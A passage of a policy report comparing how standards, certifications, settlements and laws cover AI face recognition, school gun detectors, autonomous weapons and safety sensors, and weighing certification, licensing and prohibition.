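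Britain had consulted on a law for police face recognition but had not passed one by July 2026, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide*. In October the Home Office was still asking its ethics advisers to examine how police should introduce the technology.

### ZeroEyes' designation and Evolv's settlement

American schools can buy gun detectors that have no safety certificate. ZeroEyes offers something similar to one, a designation under the SAFETY Act. In its press release *Kansas School District Integrates Industry-Leading Solution to Mitigate Gun-Related Violence* (2026), the company says its software was the first AI gun detector to receive full designation.

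Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage companies to develop anti-terrorism technology. The Department of Homeland Security examines whether a product is useful and effective against terrorism. If it grants a designation, the law limits how much the seller may have to pay in lawsuits that arise from a terrorist attack. The review gives a school some reason to think the product can work as intended. But the school cannot learn from the designation how many false alerts to expect or how the local police will respond to one. The limit on lawsuits would not apply if officers injured a pupil after a false alert, because no terrorist attack would have taken place.

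The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 settlement with Evolv bans unsupported advertising claims, so the company could comply by claiming less, without changing the scanner. The settlement still helps schools, because a vendor that has to support its claims has a reason to run proper tests.

### Weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. Among the regimes for weapons and policing, it comes closest to covering the path from sensor to physical action.

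Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks do not need this review if an operator supervises them. The exemption is meant for crews who have little time to react, but it also covers the situations in which a mistaken identification is hardest to correct.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement does not clearly cover mistaken identity. The captain of the Gettysburg intended to hit the objects on his screen but not to hit American jets, so the shooting could count as an unintended engagement or as a deliberate one based on a mistake. The directive also calls for training and clear procedures, but a weapon that passed every test can still be operated by a tired crew with faulty identification equipment.

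The department assesses its own weapons, and the public sees little of the evidence. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems.

### Coverage compared

| Regime and status in December 2026 | What it covers | Who assesses | Physical response |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61496, in use | Sensors that detect people near machines | Manufacturer or certifier | Only the signal to stop |
| IEC TS 62998, in use | Newer sensors and combinations of sensors | Manufacturer or certifier | Only the sensor's output |
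| ISO 10218:2025, in use | Robot and complete installation | Manufacturer and installer, sometimes a certifier | Yes |
| EU Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 | Machines and safety components | Manufacturer; an outside body for some categories | Yes, except for weapons and police or military machinery |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, published; TS 22440, Part 3 in draft in April | AI in and around safety functions | Nobody certifies against TR 5469 | Discussed in general terms |
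| ISO/PAS 8800, published 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Carmaker, sometimes an outside assessor | Through the car's other safety standards |
| UL 4600, in use | Safety case for an autonomous vehicle | Developer and independent assessor | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk face recognition, from 2 December 2027 | Accuracy, risk management, logs, human checks | Provider or outside body | Two people confirm before action, with exceptions |
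| Detroit settlement, in force since 2024 | Evidence before a line-up or warrant | Police supervisors; a federal court can enforce it | Yes, the arrest |
| Western Australia's rule, trial over | Each deployment and each alert | The police | Yes, the decision to stop or arrest |
| SAFETY Act designation, held by ZeroEyes | Usefulness against terrorism | Department of Homeland Security | No certification of the local police response |
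| Evolv settlement, 2024 | Advertising claims | Federal Trade Commission | No |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Autonomy in weapons | Department of Defense | Yes |

Standards, certificates and laws cover a system best when one company supplies or installs both the sensor and the machine that acts. Coverage is worst for school gun detectors, where a vendor sells the software, a district chooses who receives the alerts and a police force decides how to respond.

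### Certify, license or forbid

Vendors and certifiers tend to favour certifying the product. They argue that few buyers can test a detector themselves, and that one thorough assessment is better than hundreds of amateur ones. The Kansas district in ZeroEyes' press release, with about 350 pupils and 40 staff, could not stage thousands of trials with dummy guns, so it has to depend on someone else's tests.

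This argument is strong for a sensor that stops a robot, because the correct response is nearly always the same and the installer can measure it. It is weaker for a gun detector, because the response differs between districts. Certification can make things worse if a principal or a police officer takes it as a reason to trust a particular picture.

The second position is that a licensing body should approve each deployment as a whole. Its supporters say that whether a camera is justified depends on where it is, whom it looks for and what happens after an alert, and that a product test can't assess any of these. The EU's advance approval for live face recognition works this way, as do Western Australia's approvals, though those are internal. A licensing body could require regular drills and suspend the licence if a drill failed.

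The main difficulties are cost and independence. A district with two schools could not produce a safety case like SMIRK's for its cameras, although a state could approve a standard arrangement for small districts to copy. A licensing body that depends on the police for its information may approve nearly everything. Better conditions would not satisfy some opponents. Electronic Frontiers Australia (2026) called Western Australia's use of live face recognition "a fundamental breach" of people's rights, an objection that a lower error rate would not answer.

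Others would forbid certain actions based only on a machine's identification. Eurasia Review's article proposes testing an arrest by removing the software's suggestion from the case file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the crime. If none does, the police should not make the arrest. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

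A prohibition can be applied without knowing the error rate. It also restricts little when a milder action is available, since an officer who may not arrest someone can still ask for a name. But it cannot apply to every action, because a robot has to stop on the sensor's signal alone, and a ship's crew may have no time to find independent evidence about an approaching missile.

A written rule may also achieve little. Baltimore County had one before the Kenwood incident, and Angela Lipps alleges that one applied in her case. Detroit's rule is more promising because a court can enforce it and a supervisor has to check for independent evidence before anyone applies for a warrant. A school district could make its rule harder to bypass by building it into the dispatcher's software.
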